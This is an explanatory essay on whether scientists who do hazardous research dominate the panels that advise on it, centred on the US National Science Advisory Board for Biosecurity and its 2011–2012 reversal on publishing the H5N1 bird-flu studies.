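# Expert panels that judge the hazards of their own field

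## What do advisory bodies on hazardous research do, and when do practitioners dominate them?

Governments that fund hazardous research commonly ask panels of outside experts about its dangers, and many of the people qualified to sit on these panels do such research themselves. One long-running American example is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the secretary of health and human services and the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) on dual-use research. This is biological research that has a legitimate purpose but could also cause serious harm if misused. NIH funds research of the kind the board considers and also provides the board's staff.

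The charter on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page allows the board up to 25 voting members. The health secretary appoints them and picks the chair. The charter lists biology, infectious diseases, public health, ethics and national security as fields of expertise, along with 21 optional ones, including virology, plant health, law enforcement, export controls and a "public perspective". Eight federal departments and offices, including Defense, Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, send non-voting members. An NIH employee, the designated federal officer, calls or approves every meeting, prepares and approves every agenda, attends throughout, and may adjourn a meeting when that is in the public interest.

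In September 2026 the board had five voting members, far fewer than its charter allows. The charter took effect in April 2024 for two years, and NIH's page shows no renewal. Even a committee that Congress has required by statute cannot do business after its charter lapses until it has a new one, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service overview by Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024). The lapse does not abolish such a committee.

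### Advising, regulating and funding

An advisory body makes recommendations, while a regulator makes binding rules and can punish those who break them, and a funder decides which projects get money and on what conditions. The NSABB only advises, and federal officials make the final decision on its recommendations. When the board was created, Miller reported in *New US board for biosecurity* that the government had chosen voluntary guidelines over laws with penalties.

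Much of the binding oversight of American pathogen research works through funding, so the funder does part of a regulator's job. Reason (2025) described an arrangement in which agencies such as NIH decided which experiments qualified for tougher scrutiny. The magazine noted that biosafety advocates would prefer public oversight outside the department that funds the work, but that this would take an act of Congress.

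The dispute is over gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or able to infect new hosts. Its defenders expect it to help with vaccines and early detection of dangerous strains, while its critics fear that an accident or misuse of the results could start an epidemic. The *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (ASPR, 2026), published in July by the health department's preparedness arm, bars federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. A project that might fit that description first needs a recommendation from an independent third-party review body. Clemson University's (2026) summary of the policy lists seven outcomes that make research dangerous in this sense, including undermining vaccines, conferring resistance to treatments and reconstituting an extinct agent.

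AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise on their risks, are a newer counterpart to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The NSABB's current assignment covers AI models and biological design tools that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and it refers the board to draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. The NSABB has part-time members, but an institute that does its own testing relies on permanent technical staff, so a study of the institute's composition has to look at where those staff come from.

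A finding by any of these bodies is permissive if it lets the work go ahead with few conditions, and restrictive if it halts, limits or conditions the work. The policy that follows is poor evidence of how a panel leaned, because a government can ignore a restrictive report or tighten the rules after a permissive one.

### Three measures of dominance

A practitioner is someone whose work, funding or career lies in the research or technology under review. Practitioners dominate a body when they hold most of its seats or control its agenda, evidence or staff.

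Whether practitioners dominate a panel depends on how broadly one defines the research under review. Going by job titles, the five voting members on NIH's roster are an emeritus professor of immunology and microbial disease, an associate professor of biomedical engineering, a safety manager at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, the senior director of a hospital system's special pathogens programme, and a university research administrator, who chairs. Perhaps one of the five is a practitioner if the research means laboratory work on dangerous microbes, but at least four are if it means all the life-science work that the rules would affect. Both definitions are defensible, so a claim that practitioners dominate a panel is safest when they are a majority under both.

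Who controls an advisory board's agenda and evidence can matter more than who sits on it. Under its earlier charter, HHS's *NSABB Charter* (2016), the board gave advice "as requested", and some requests contained assumptions. For one assignment, the board had to consider the scope of federal policy on enhanced pathogens in terms of preserving the benefits of the research while minimising its risks. Members who kept strictly to those terms would discuss how to run the experiments and might never discuss whether to run them. NIH made some of these requests, and the White House science office and the National Security Council jointly commissioned one review.

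The charter budgets $43,539 for 0.2 of a person-year of staff support, roughly one employee for one day a week. A board with so little help presumably relies for evidence on what its members already know and what agencies or contractors provide.

The remaining measure is how much a board depends on its host agency. The statute, in Counsel Stack's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, directs the health secretary to establish the board "acting through the Director of NIH". NIH decides, among other things, when the board meets. The charter's estimate is about three meetings a year, but NIH's list shows none between May 2017 and January 2020, and none after November 2024.

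Under the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the regulation now in force, nearly every federal advisory committee has a designated officer who approves its agenda and can adjourn its meetings. Unlike many of these committees, the NSABB reviews work that its host pays for. Dependence could also make advice more restrictive. Unless a statute or directive provides otherwise, members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, and political leaders hostile to the research could use the same powers against it.

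### What US law requires of the members

Two laws affect who may sit on such a panel and what they may do there. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers the committee as a whole, and federal ethics law its individual members.

The Act requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view and in the functions it performs. It also calls for safeguards against inappropriate influence by the appointing authority or any special interest, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2013) from the General Services Administration, which oversees federal advisory committees. These requirements are broad, and the National Academies, the country's main scientific academies, have pointed out that the guidelines apply to committees created by the executive branch only "to the extent they are applicable", a limit the Act never defines. Courts have seldom enforced the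 balance clause.

Regulation sets the detailed requirements for balanced membership, and GSA has reduced them. Stuessy and Marchsteiner report that under the older rules, an agency setting up a committee at its own discretion had to file a membership balance plan covering, among other things, the viewpoints it wanted and how it would find candidates. In December 2025 GSA rewrote the rule as part of a deregulatory programme. Its *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) lists removing unnecessary language as one of the aims. Agencies must still give their criteria for choosing a balanced membership, but on viewpoints the new text mostly lists what they "should consider", such as the groups a recommendation might affect.

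The balance of a committee mandated by Congress, like the NSABB, depends first on how Congress wrote the statute. The board's charter lists fields of expertise but does not set a number of seats for any of them. The health secretary could fill all 25 seats from 25 different fields and still appoint nobody who thinks a given kind of experiment should stop. Another health department panel, the National Biodefense Science Board, has more fixed membership rules. According to ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)*, four of its 13 voting members represent industry, four represent academia, and the other five include a practising clinician and someone from a health consumers' organisation. These rules divide seats by sector, but the appointing official still decides which opinions about risk are represented.

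A member's legal status determines which ethics rules apply. Most outside experts serve as special government employees, who work for the government for no more than 130 days in a year. They must use their own best judgement, disclose their finances and deal with any conflict of interest. Representatives speak for an outside group, such as an industry or a trade union. They are expected to be partial, so agencies do not review them for conflicts. NSABB voting members must be eligible to serve as special government employees.

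Agencies have misapplied these categories. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, found that some agencies appointed experts as "representatives" of their own fields, which exempted them from conflict-of-interest review. The Office of Government Ethics agreed that this was improper.

The main criminal provision, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, forbids an official to take part personally and substantially in a particular government matter that affects his or her financial interests. The text in Counsel Stack's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* expressly covers special government employees and "the rendering of advice", so members of purely advisory panels are not exempt. The provision also covers the interests of a member's spouse, minor child, business partner, employer and any prospective employer with whom the member is negotiating,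 according to the Office of Government Ethics's *18 U.S.C. § 208*. It applies only if there is a close causal link between the government matter and the effect on the interest.

A member with a conflict of interest can recuse themselves from the matter, or the agency can grant a waiver. The regulation in Chan Robles' *Individual Waivers* provides a waiver specifically for advisory committee members, which requires the agency to certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. In a small specialty, where few people understand the work and most of them have a financial stake in it, the practitioners closest to the research meet that test most easily.

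Recusal can be a problem on a small board because it lowers the quorum. The NSABB's quorum is a majority of the members eligible to vote, excluding those who have recused themselves. With five members, the quorum is three. If two recuse themselves, it drops to two, so two people could conduct the business of a board designed for 25.

### A shareholding and a point of view

American law is much better equipped to deal with conflicts of interest than with professional bias. A conflict of interest is a personal stake, usually financial, that could affect a member's judgement. Professional bias is a tendency to favour one side because of training, loyalty or published views, in a member with no financial stake in the decision.

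Suppose two virologists sit on a panel considering new limits on experiments that make influenza viruses more transmissible. One owns shares in a company whose main contract is for such experiments. She reports the shares on a form, an ethics official asks whether the panel's advice could directly affect their value, and she either recuses herself or obtains a waiver. The other owns no shares but has spent twenty years on these experiments, trained many of the people who now do them, and argued in print that they are worth the risk. The form has no place to report any of this, and section 208 does not cover it. The fair-balance clause might, but it concerns the balance of the whole panel, so the natural remedy is to appoint someone who disagrees with him.

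Many real cases fall between these two. If the panel were judging a grant application from the second virologist's own university, his employer's interest would count under section 208. But a body like the NSABB mostly gives general advice about a whole field. Such advice is less closely tied to any one university's income, and even less closely to a grant that he hopes to apply for in three years.

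There are decent reasons for the law to cover panel members' financial interests but not their opinions. An official can verify a shareholding, but a scientist's opinion about an experiment is hard to separate from his or her knowledge of it. A ban on members with published views would also exclude a researcher who had spent twenty years warning against the same experiments, and it would give the appointing authority an easy way to get rid of critics. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* adds a practical reason for including researchers in its discussion of why the NSABB exists. Security policy creates tension between funding agencies and the scientists they fund, and most people in the debate consider advice from all parties essential to managing it.

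None of this establishes that professional bias changes what panels recommend. A board full of virologists that lets an experiment proceed may have favoured its own field or judged the evidence correctly, and an observer cannot tell which from the membership list alone. To detect bias, an observer would need to know whether a differently composed panel would have given different advice on the same evidence. Panels with different members will often call different witnesses and commission different studies, so they may disagree because they saw different evidence rather than because their members were inclined to judge it differently.

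## How could a panel's membership change its findings?

A panel of practitioners might permit more research than a panel of outsiders, even if every member were honest and obeyed every ethics rule. Some members may gain from the research, or may have come to think of it as safe while working in similar laboratories. Others may defer to a respected colleague, or hear only from speakers the host agency picked. Each of these influences can occur without the others, and a rule aimed at one may do nothing about the rest.

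### Who nominates the members

Agency staff have traditionally supplied most of the nominations for federal advisory committees, according to WebExhibits. Staff at a funding agency presumably know the scientists they fund best, so even an official with no preference about the outcome could nominate mostly practitioners. Self-selection adds to the effect, because few people spend years training for work they consider too dangerous to do.

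Political officials can also intervene in the choice of panel members. Wagner (2026) argues that they have ultimate control over which outside scientists review agency science, and that they often leave no record of how they used that control. According to WebExhibits, the Bush administration blocked the nomination of Bruce Lanphear, who directed a children's environmental health centre, in favour of candidates suggested by the lead industry.

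To balance a panel, an agency needs to know what the candidates think. GAO found that many agencies did not systematically collect this information, even from candidates' earlier public statements on the matter under review. It favoured taking public nominations and publishing how agencies find and screen members. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020) reports that more than 75,000 outside experts serve on over a thousand federal committees, but that little is known about whether these committees meet the fair-balance requirement.

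Countries also differ in what they look for in an adviser. Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, found that American agencies give the most weight to professional standing, while British officials look for individual judgement and a record of public service. German committees are usually designed to include every relevant viewpoint, and legislation often specifies their membership in detail. The American approach seems the most likely to fill a panel with practitioners, because the people with the highest standing in a field usually work in it.

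### What a member stands to gain

A simple rule is to permit a hazardous experiment when its benefit B exceeds the probability of disaster p multiplied by the loss L that a disaster would cause. The highest tolerable probability is then B/L. A member who also receives a private benefit b, such as a grant or a more secure career, will tolerate a probability of up to (B+b)/L.

Suppose an experiment would bring the public a benefit of B = 10, an accident would cause a loss of L = 10,000, and a panel member would privately gain a further b = 5 from the experiment. The highest acceptable probability of an accident is then 0.10% for the public and 0.15% for the member. At a probability of 0.05%, the member and a disinterested colleague would both permit the experiment, and at 0.20% they would both refuse it. The private stake changes the member's vote only when the probability falls between the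 two limits, so it matters only in fairly close cases.

A practitioner may also have more to lose than other people, since an accident could ruin the field's reputation. But in this example the private benefit of 5 is half the public benefit, so the extra private loss would have to be 5,000, half the public loss, to cancel it. A practitioner's stake can also be negative, for instance if the experiment would help a rival laboratory.

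In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), economist Danielle Li built a similar model of grant review at NIH. A reviewer gains privately when the committee funds a project in his own area, and he lowers his bar for recommending it by exactly the amount of that gain. The committee knows which projects are in his area, but it still follows his advice on them if the gain is modest, because he knows more about them than it does. Above a certain level of gain, the committee can learn nothing from him and funds none of these projects. By the same logic, practitioners have reason to worry about dominating a panel, since officials might discount everything it recommends.

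### Risk estimates learned in training

A member with no private stake can still be too permissive if they underestimate p. In the example above, someone who believes the risk is a tenth of its true value will permit experiments whose true probability of disaster is as high as 1%. A private benefit would have to be 90, nine times the public benefit, to have the same effect. Errors in estimating risk could therefore matter far more than money, and conflict-of-interest rules do not address them.

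Shared training can produce such errors because risk estimates depend on assumptions that data often cannot settle. Jasanoff describes how American regulators in the 1970s estimated the danger of cancer-causing chemicals. They assumed that no exposure was safe, that risk fell in a straight line from high doses to low ones, and that people were as sensitive as the most sensitive test animals. The affected industries called these assumptions scientifically untenable. Two toxicologists with different training could read the same animal study and report very different risks. Risk estimates for pathogen research need similar assumptions, such as whether a virus that spreads among ferrets would also spread among people.

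In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Jasanoff asked who should define good science when scientific claims incorporate social factors and are open to negotiation. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she argued that the process of giving advice creates the boundary between science and policy, which does not exist in advance. A panel can thus make a value judgement while believing that it is answering a technical question, and if all its members learned the same assumptions, probably nobody will notice.

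A panel's membership can change its findings even when its members act in good faith. Jasanoff cites Britain's "mad cow" disaster of the 1990s as a case that showed how a narrow group of experts can err. Shared training could also make a field too cautious, as industry said of the cancer regulators. Surveys comparing specialists' estimates with other people's have had mixed results.

### Deference to colleagues

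Members who are unsure often follow someone who knows the subject better. The procedure of NIH grant committees encourages this. According to Li, up to three assigned reviewers present their opinions before the whole committee discusses an application and votes on it. The anonymous vote protects members from resentful colleagues, but they all cast it after hearing the specialists' opinions.

A panel can adopt one member's mistake even if the others defer to that member only some of the time. Suppose each member of a large panel would judge correctly 65% of the time alone, but sometimes adopts the view of one eminent colleague instead. When the colleague is wrong, the others are right only if they keep their own view and that view is correct. If they defer more than about 23% of the time, each is more likely to be wrong than right when the colleague is wrong, and the majority will usually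 repeat the mistake.

It is less clear that deference among panel members makes a panel more likely to permit hazardous work. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators scored research proposals, saw other people's scores, and could then revise their own. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. Their intellectual closeness to the other evaluators had no measurable effect. If hazard panels work similarly, one sceptic could have more influence than one enthusiast. But evaluators who score proposals for strangers have less reason to avoid conflict than virologists who will review one another's grants for decades.

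### Control of speakers and data

A panel can also reach a permissive finding because of what it hears. In a 2012 letter, NSABB member Michael Osterholm accused NIH officials of designing the agenda and speaker list of a meeting on bird-flu experiments to produce the vote that followed. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports one of his complaints, that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same type of research themselves. Osterholm's university centre publishes CIDRAP News, but Scientific American also covered the letter in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

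NIH denied the charge. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), Amy Patterson, an NIH official, replied that the agency had sent members the draft agenda for comment and could find no response from Osterholm. She also said the board's members were subject experts chosen for their ability to give impartial advice. This second point is weaker if the members relied on the speakers for facts outside their specialties.

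Outsiders usually find it hard to check how a panel reached its conclusions. Sociologist Stephen Hilgartner compared three National Academies reports on diet and health, one influential, one largely discredited and one cancelled before publication. His book *Science on Stage* treats expert advice as a performance in which advisers decide what the audience sees. Hilgartner (2000), in *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts*, explains that confidentiality hides disagreements that might undermine a report's appearance of unity. The same techniques help the Academies control their committees by merging individual voices into a collective one. A reader of the final report may be unable to tell whether practitioners persuaded the other members, outvoted them or met no resistance.

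Opening the meetings might not solve this, because members may move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Hilgartner thinks some control of information is inevitable, so the practical choice is who has it.

### A worked vote

Changing a panel's membership can shift the probability of a decision by more than any two members differ in their probability of voting for it. In a hypothetical panel of 15 that decides by majority, each practitioner votes to permit an experiment with probability 0.65, and each outsider with probability 0.45. The table gives the chance of a majority to permit, which takes at least eight votes.

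| Practitioners on the panel | All votes independent | Practitioners vote as a bloc, outsiders independently | Each group votes as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46.8% | 49.1% | 45% |
| 8 | 67.6% | 65% | 65% |
| 12 | 81.3% | 65% | 65% |

Majority voting magnifies small individual leanings. If members vote independently, increasing the number of practitioners on a panel from three to 12 raises the chance of permission by about 34 percentage points, although each practitioner is only 20 points more likely than an outsider to vote for it.

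Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 holds that if members judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Real panels lack that independence. Members with the same evidence, concepts and methods tend to be right or wrong together even in a secret ballot, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels are in this position. If the evidence is misleading, adding members who read it the same way will not correct the majority's judgment.

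When panelists' views are correlated, the number of practitioners matters less in some ranges and more in others. If each group votes as a bloc, replacing four of the 12 practitioners with outsiders leaves the chance of permission at 65%, but replacing a fifth gives outsiders the majority and cuts the chance to 45%. A vote of 12 to three is also much weaker evidence about the experiment than it appears to be, since the 12 may amount to one opinion.

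The evidence a panel hears can affect its findings as much as its membership does. If 15 outsiders voted independently, each with a 0.45 probability of voting to permit the experiment, the panel would permit it about 35% of the time. If one-sided presentations raised each member's probability to 0.55, the panel would permit it about 65% of the time, close to the rate for a panel with eight practitioners. An official could therefore make a permissive finding more likely by choosing the speakers, without changing the membership.

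### The case for practitioners

Practitioners may permit more experiments because they understand the experiments better, and a panel without practitioners could make mistakes that its members would not notice.

Much of what practitioners know about accidents is not written down. Someone who has worked under a containment protocol knows which steps tired people skip and which alarms go off so often that everyone ignores them. This knowledge can make a panel's advice stricter. It can also keep the panel from spending its effort on a frightening scenario that the biology makes very unlikely, or from accepting an inflated claim about an experiment's benefits.

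Practitioners also notice when a rule will not work. Viruses mutate whenever they grow, so a rule that required special review of anything that might alter a virus could cover routine laboratory work and leave reviewers too little time for the few experiments that deserve attention. A virologist would see this at once and suggest a narrower definition. But that definition might also exempt the virologist's own experiments, and the other members may not know enough to judge whether it is too narrow.

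A panel's membership can also affect compliance. Oversight often depends on scientists to recognise and report that their own experiments might be dangerous. They are more likely to do so if they think the people who wrote the rules understood the work, and respected colleagues on the panel can vouch for that. But public trust also matters. Jasanoff found that advisory processes satisfied participants most when panels negotiated technical and value questions together and advisers remained answerable to the people affected.

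In *Improving Scientific Advice to Government* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), Frederick Anderson, a lawyer with 30 years' service on National Academies panels, made a general case against screening panelists for neutrality. He argued that the more expert candidates are, the more likely they are to have financial ties and published opinions. In his view, strict vetting therefore removes knowledge along with bias, and the paperwork and public scrutiny discourage good scientists from serving. He would still exclude people with acute financial conflicts or intensely advocated policy positions. For everyone else he preferred disclosure, with the other panelists questioning members about their biases in confidence. He called his evidence impressionistic and had no survey data.

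His remedy depends on the other panelists not sharing a member's bias. It may work well on a panel that assesses a chemical, where industry and environmental groups can each name scientists who doubt the other side. But in a small research field, the colleagues who are supposed to correct a member's bias may have trained in the same laboratories and applied for the same grants.

### Better informed and more lenient

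Psychologists who study judgements made under uncertainty use signal detection theory to distinguish sensitivity from criterion. For a panel, sensitivity is how well it tells safe experiments from dangerous ones, and the criterion is how much reassurance it needs before it says yes. Votes depend on both, and a panel's voting record doesn't separate them. One group can have better sensitivity and a more lenient criterion than another.

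Suppose a panel of practitioners and a panel of outsiders each review 100 safe experiments and 100 dangerous ones. The practitioners are better at telling the two kinds apart (their sensitivity, d′, is 2, and the outsiders' is 1), but they are also more lenient about what they permit. The outsiders permit 69 of the safe experiments and 31 of the dangerous ones, while the practitioners permit 96 and 40. The practitioners make fewer mistakes overall, 44 compared with 62, but they permit nine more dangerous experiments.

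Which panel is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The practitioners permit 27 more safe experiments but also those nine dangerous ones, so they do better only if permitting a dangerous experiment is less than about three times as harmful as blocking a safe one. If safe proposals outnumber dangerous ones by ten to one, that threshold rises to about 30 times. Permitting an experiment that could start a pandemic might be far more than 30 times as harmful as blocking a safe one.

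In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, the published version of her NIH study, Li (2017) concluded that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of expertise weakly outweighed the harm from bias. But a mistaken grant usually wastes only money and time, so the harm from bias could outweigh the benefits of expertise when the mistake is allowing a dangerous experiment.

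If the invented practitioners used a criterion strict enough to permit only 69 of the safe experiments, the same number as the outsiders, they would permit about seven dangerous ones instead of 40. A government could try to get this result by asking practitioners how likely an accident is and letting others decide how much risk to accept. That would keep practitioners' leniency out of the decision, but it would not correct an estimate of the risk that was too low.

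## Why did the US biosecurity board reverse itself on the bird-flu papers?

In November 2011 the NSABB advised against publishing two bird-flu studies in full. Four months later it advised that both could be published. Mostly the same people took part in both decisions, so the reversal helps show what besides new membership can change a panel's advice.

### The two studies

H5N1 is a bird-flu virus that seldom infects people. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, it had killed more than half of the few who caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Some scientists thought this death rate was too high because it counted only severe hospital cases. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, each produced a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers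 use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier worked with H5N1, while Kawaoka made a hybrid of H5N1 and a milder flu virus.

In 2006, an expert panel convened by NIH called for experiments on how bird flu might come to spread between people, and NIH then funded both projects, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, said it paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". Paul Keim, a microbiologist and the NSABB's acting chair, thought they should have. The experiments fell into at least two of the seven categories that a National Academies panel had said needed close scrutiny.

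### The first recommendation

Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the NSABB, recalled in *H5N1* (2014) that the White House's National Security Staff saw the manuscripts and took its concerns to the health department, which asked the board for advice. Eight members received copies in October 2011, and the rest of the board soon joined them. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls.

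On 21 November the board recommended that the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended such a restriction before. In 2005 it had cleared two papers on the 1918 pandemic virus for full publication, a decision Keim later said he partly regretted.

The board held two votes in November. Keim (2012), in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*, told the Senate that members unanimously opposed full publication but split over whether to recommend redacted versions. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction at first but changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work.

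The government announced the recommendation on 20 December and accepted it. CTV News reported that the journals and authors reluctantly agreed, provided that someone set up a system for sharing the missing details with researchers who needed them. Nobody managed to set one up, and by February the board was under pressure to reconsider.

### Geneva, then Bethesda

On 16 and 17 February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) held a closed meeting in Geneva on the studies. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented their work, including unpublished data, and explained that the viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, a point not everyone had understood. Scientific American described the attendees as mostly academic flu researchers. Twenty-two scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. They preferred delaying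 the complete papers to rushing out redacted ones.

Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had funded both studies, then asked the NSABB to reconsider its advice, according to MDedge's *Controversy Over H5N1 Flu Continues*. The board met at NIH on 29 and 30 March, while about 60 administrators, officials and non-voting members watched. Members had two hours to read the revised manuscripts in silence. They then heard from both authors and reportedly questioned Fouchier for two hours. They also received a classified security briefing, and NIH's director, Francis Collins, explained why a system for sharing redacted details could not be ready soon.

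The board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's. The second recommendation was conditional on Fouchier clarifying several scientific points and leaving out any further information that would help others make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might improve surveillance and vaccine planning, and that the United States would cause international resentment by withholding them. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse immediately. They also doubted that mutations selected in a laboratory would match those arising in nature, and feared that surveillance teams might look for the wrong ones. Several members told CTV News that NIH posted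 the report without giving them a chance to approve the final wording.

### Who sat on the board

Press reports put the number of voting members at 21 to 23. The table groups 11 of them by field, based on their jobs as listed in the press and in board records such as NSABB (2010), the agenda for a public consultation.

| Field | Members | Position on Fouchier's paper in March 2012, where public |
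|---|---|---|
| Microbiology, virology and molecular biology | Kenneth Berns, Arturo Casadevall, Lynn Enquist, Michael Imperiale, Paul Keim, David Relman | Imperiale for, Relman against; Keim declined to say |
| Medicine | Stanley Lemon | |
| Biosafety | Joseph Kanabrocki | |
| Public health | Michael Osterholm | Against |
| Law | Susan Ehrlich, Christine Grant | Ehrlich against |

Most of these 11 worked in the life sciences, so they were practitioners of the research under review if that is defined as biology in general. None held a post specifically in making flu viruses more transmissible. The 11 may not be typical of the whole board, since reporters tend to call its scientists.

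The three dissenters named in the table were not all outsiders to the field. Ehrlich was a judge, but Relman was a microbiologist at Stanford, and Osterholm directed one of five NIH-supported flu research centres. Osterholm also said he favoured this kind of research.

### Osterholm's letter and NIH's reply

On 12 April, Osterholm sent a letter to Amy Patterson, to whom the board reported, accusing NIH of slanting the March meeting. Someone leaked it to *Science* and *Nature* the next day. He did not suggest a "sinister motive", but thought officials had been looking for a way out of a difficult situation when they should have been weighing risks against benefits. Patterson replied by letter on 25 April. The table draws on CIDRAP News's accounts of the two letters and on 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012).

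| Osterholm's complaint | Patterson's reply |
|---|---|
| The agenda gave a one-sided picture and led the board to reverse its advice. | The board's task was to judge revised papers and new data, not to reconsider the old versions. There was "no 'right answer'" that NIH wanted. Members received the draft agenda on 21 March, and NIH found no comments from Osterholm. |
| The experts on how easily others could repeat the work did such work themselves, and the decision would affect them. | The board's own experts discussed this question at length, and most judged that the papers would not immediately enable misuse. |
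| Senior flu researchers who did not do such experiments were absent, although he had tried to have them included. | NIH received no suggestions from him about whom to invite. |
| Nobody from the front line of H5N1 surveillance in animals spoke. | An official from the Department of Agriculture and WHO's assistant director-general for health security took part. |
| The security briefing was "incomplete" and "useless", and ignored the danger from irresponsible scientists. | Several agencies gave the briefing and answered questions. Many members called it "thorough and helpful". |
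| The decision merely put off the hard policy questions until the next paper. | The board had a specific task concerning two manuscripts. The government was working on the larger issue separately. |

Patterson's reply is strongest on procedure. Osterholm could have objected to the agenda before the meeting, though members received it only eight days ahead. She also pointed out that he had presented some of the supposedly missing views himself. Her answer about surveillance is weaker, because a senior WHO official could not necessarily speak to conditions on poultry farms. Osterholm had wanted experts from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health. Officials at both had told him that the mutation data would do little for surveillance in most of the affected countries without major new resources, according to the extracts in Pandemic Information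 News' *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (2012).

The two accounts of the missing flu researchers conflict, unless Osterholm made his suggestions to someone other than Patterson's office. Osterholm gave a clearer idea of what such researchers might have told the board by quoting a flu virologist who saw real benefits in the research and had not decided which policy was best, but feared "a rush to judgment for full publication" among his colleagues. Different speakers, even from within flu virology, could have given the board a more cautious view.

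Relman said the issues in the letter deserved serious attention, and Ehrlich called its points "very valid". Both had voted with Osterholm on the losing side, so they were hardly neutral about the meeting.

### What changed between the votes

New members did not cause the reversal. In 2014, NIH replaced 11 members who had served since the board began in 2005, according to CIDRAP News' *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board*, so about half the board served through both decisions. Keim did not mention any change among the other members when he explained the reversal to the Senate.

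Absences did not cause the reversal either. Scientific American counted 22 voting members in the autumn, and 18 voted in March. If the other four had attended and opposed Fouchier's paper, the board would still have approved it by 12 to 10. Since the board had unanimously opposed full publication in November, many of the 12 must have changed their position.

The board's members could have reversed their position without changing their minds about the danger. In November they could choose redaction. By the end of March, officials had persuaded them that redaction would not work, which left publishing in full or not at all. A member who liked redaction best, full publication second and suppression least would have opposed full publication in November and supported it in March.

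This would also explain why the board treated the two papers differently in March after treating them alike in November. Once redaction was no longer an option, every member could prefer publishing Kawaoka's work on a milder hybrid virus to suppressing it, but they disagreed about publishing Fouchier's on a more worrying one. Several members' comments support this explanation. Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that the board had found it "couldn't make redaction work". Keim and several colleagues told Scientific American that they would still have preferred controlled access.

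The legal obstacle to redaction seems to have been real. Board members had some reason to be wary when Collins described it, because he led the agency that had funded the studies. But Ehrlich, a critic of the process, reported that the Dutch government had itself invoked European export-control law. Restricting the papers could also have disrupted a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu samples. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as withholding information from them.

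New evidence about the viruses probably changed some votes as well. The board said in its public statement after the meeting (NSABB, 2012) that additional information had changed its assessment of the risks and benefits. In *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a set of slides for NIH advisers, Patterson (2012) noted the clarification that Fouchier's virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air. Relman saw the same revisions but found no evidence in them that the virus was less dangerous than its natural parent. He also complained of too little time to assess data that no outside scientist had reviewed. According to Keim, even the 12 who voted to publish were uneasy about this uncertainty.

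Some of the new evidence remained secret. According to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, Fouchier told reporters that new epidemiological information illustrated the benefits of the research, but nobody would say who had produced it or what it showed.

The security briefing is the best evidence that flu researchers were not solely responsible for the reversal. It was given by officials from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center, who had no laboratories to protect. Keim testified that many members came away with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that refusing to publish would probably have bad political consequences. Osterholm also thought the briefing had influenced many members, which is partly why its gaps worried him.

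The new federal policy, which the government released on 29 March during the meeting, is a weaker explanation. It required agencies to review research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The board said the policy had informed its decision, but a rule for catching risky projects earlier could not make two finished papers safer to publish. At most, it could reassure members that they were not setting a precedent. Keim objected that the policy did not require review by disinterested people.

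The remaining possible explanations are the choice of speakers and the influence of NIH. The authors and other flu specialists presented new data but also had a personal interest in publication, so the effect of each on the vote can't be measured. Many board members also depended on NIH grants. Imperiale admitted that the risk of offending his funder had crossed his mind, though he said he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea that his institute would take revenge "preposterous".

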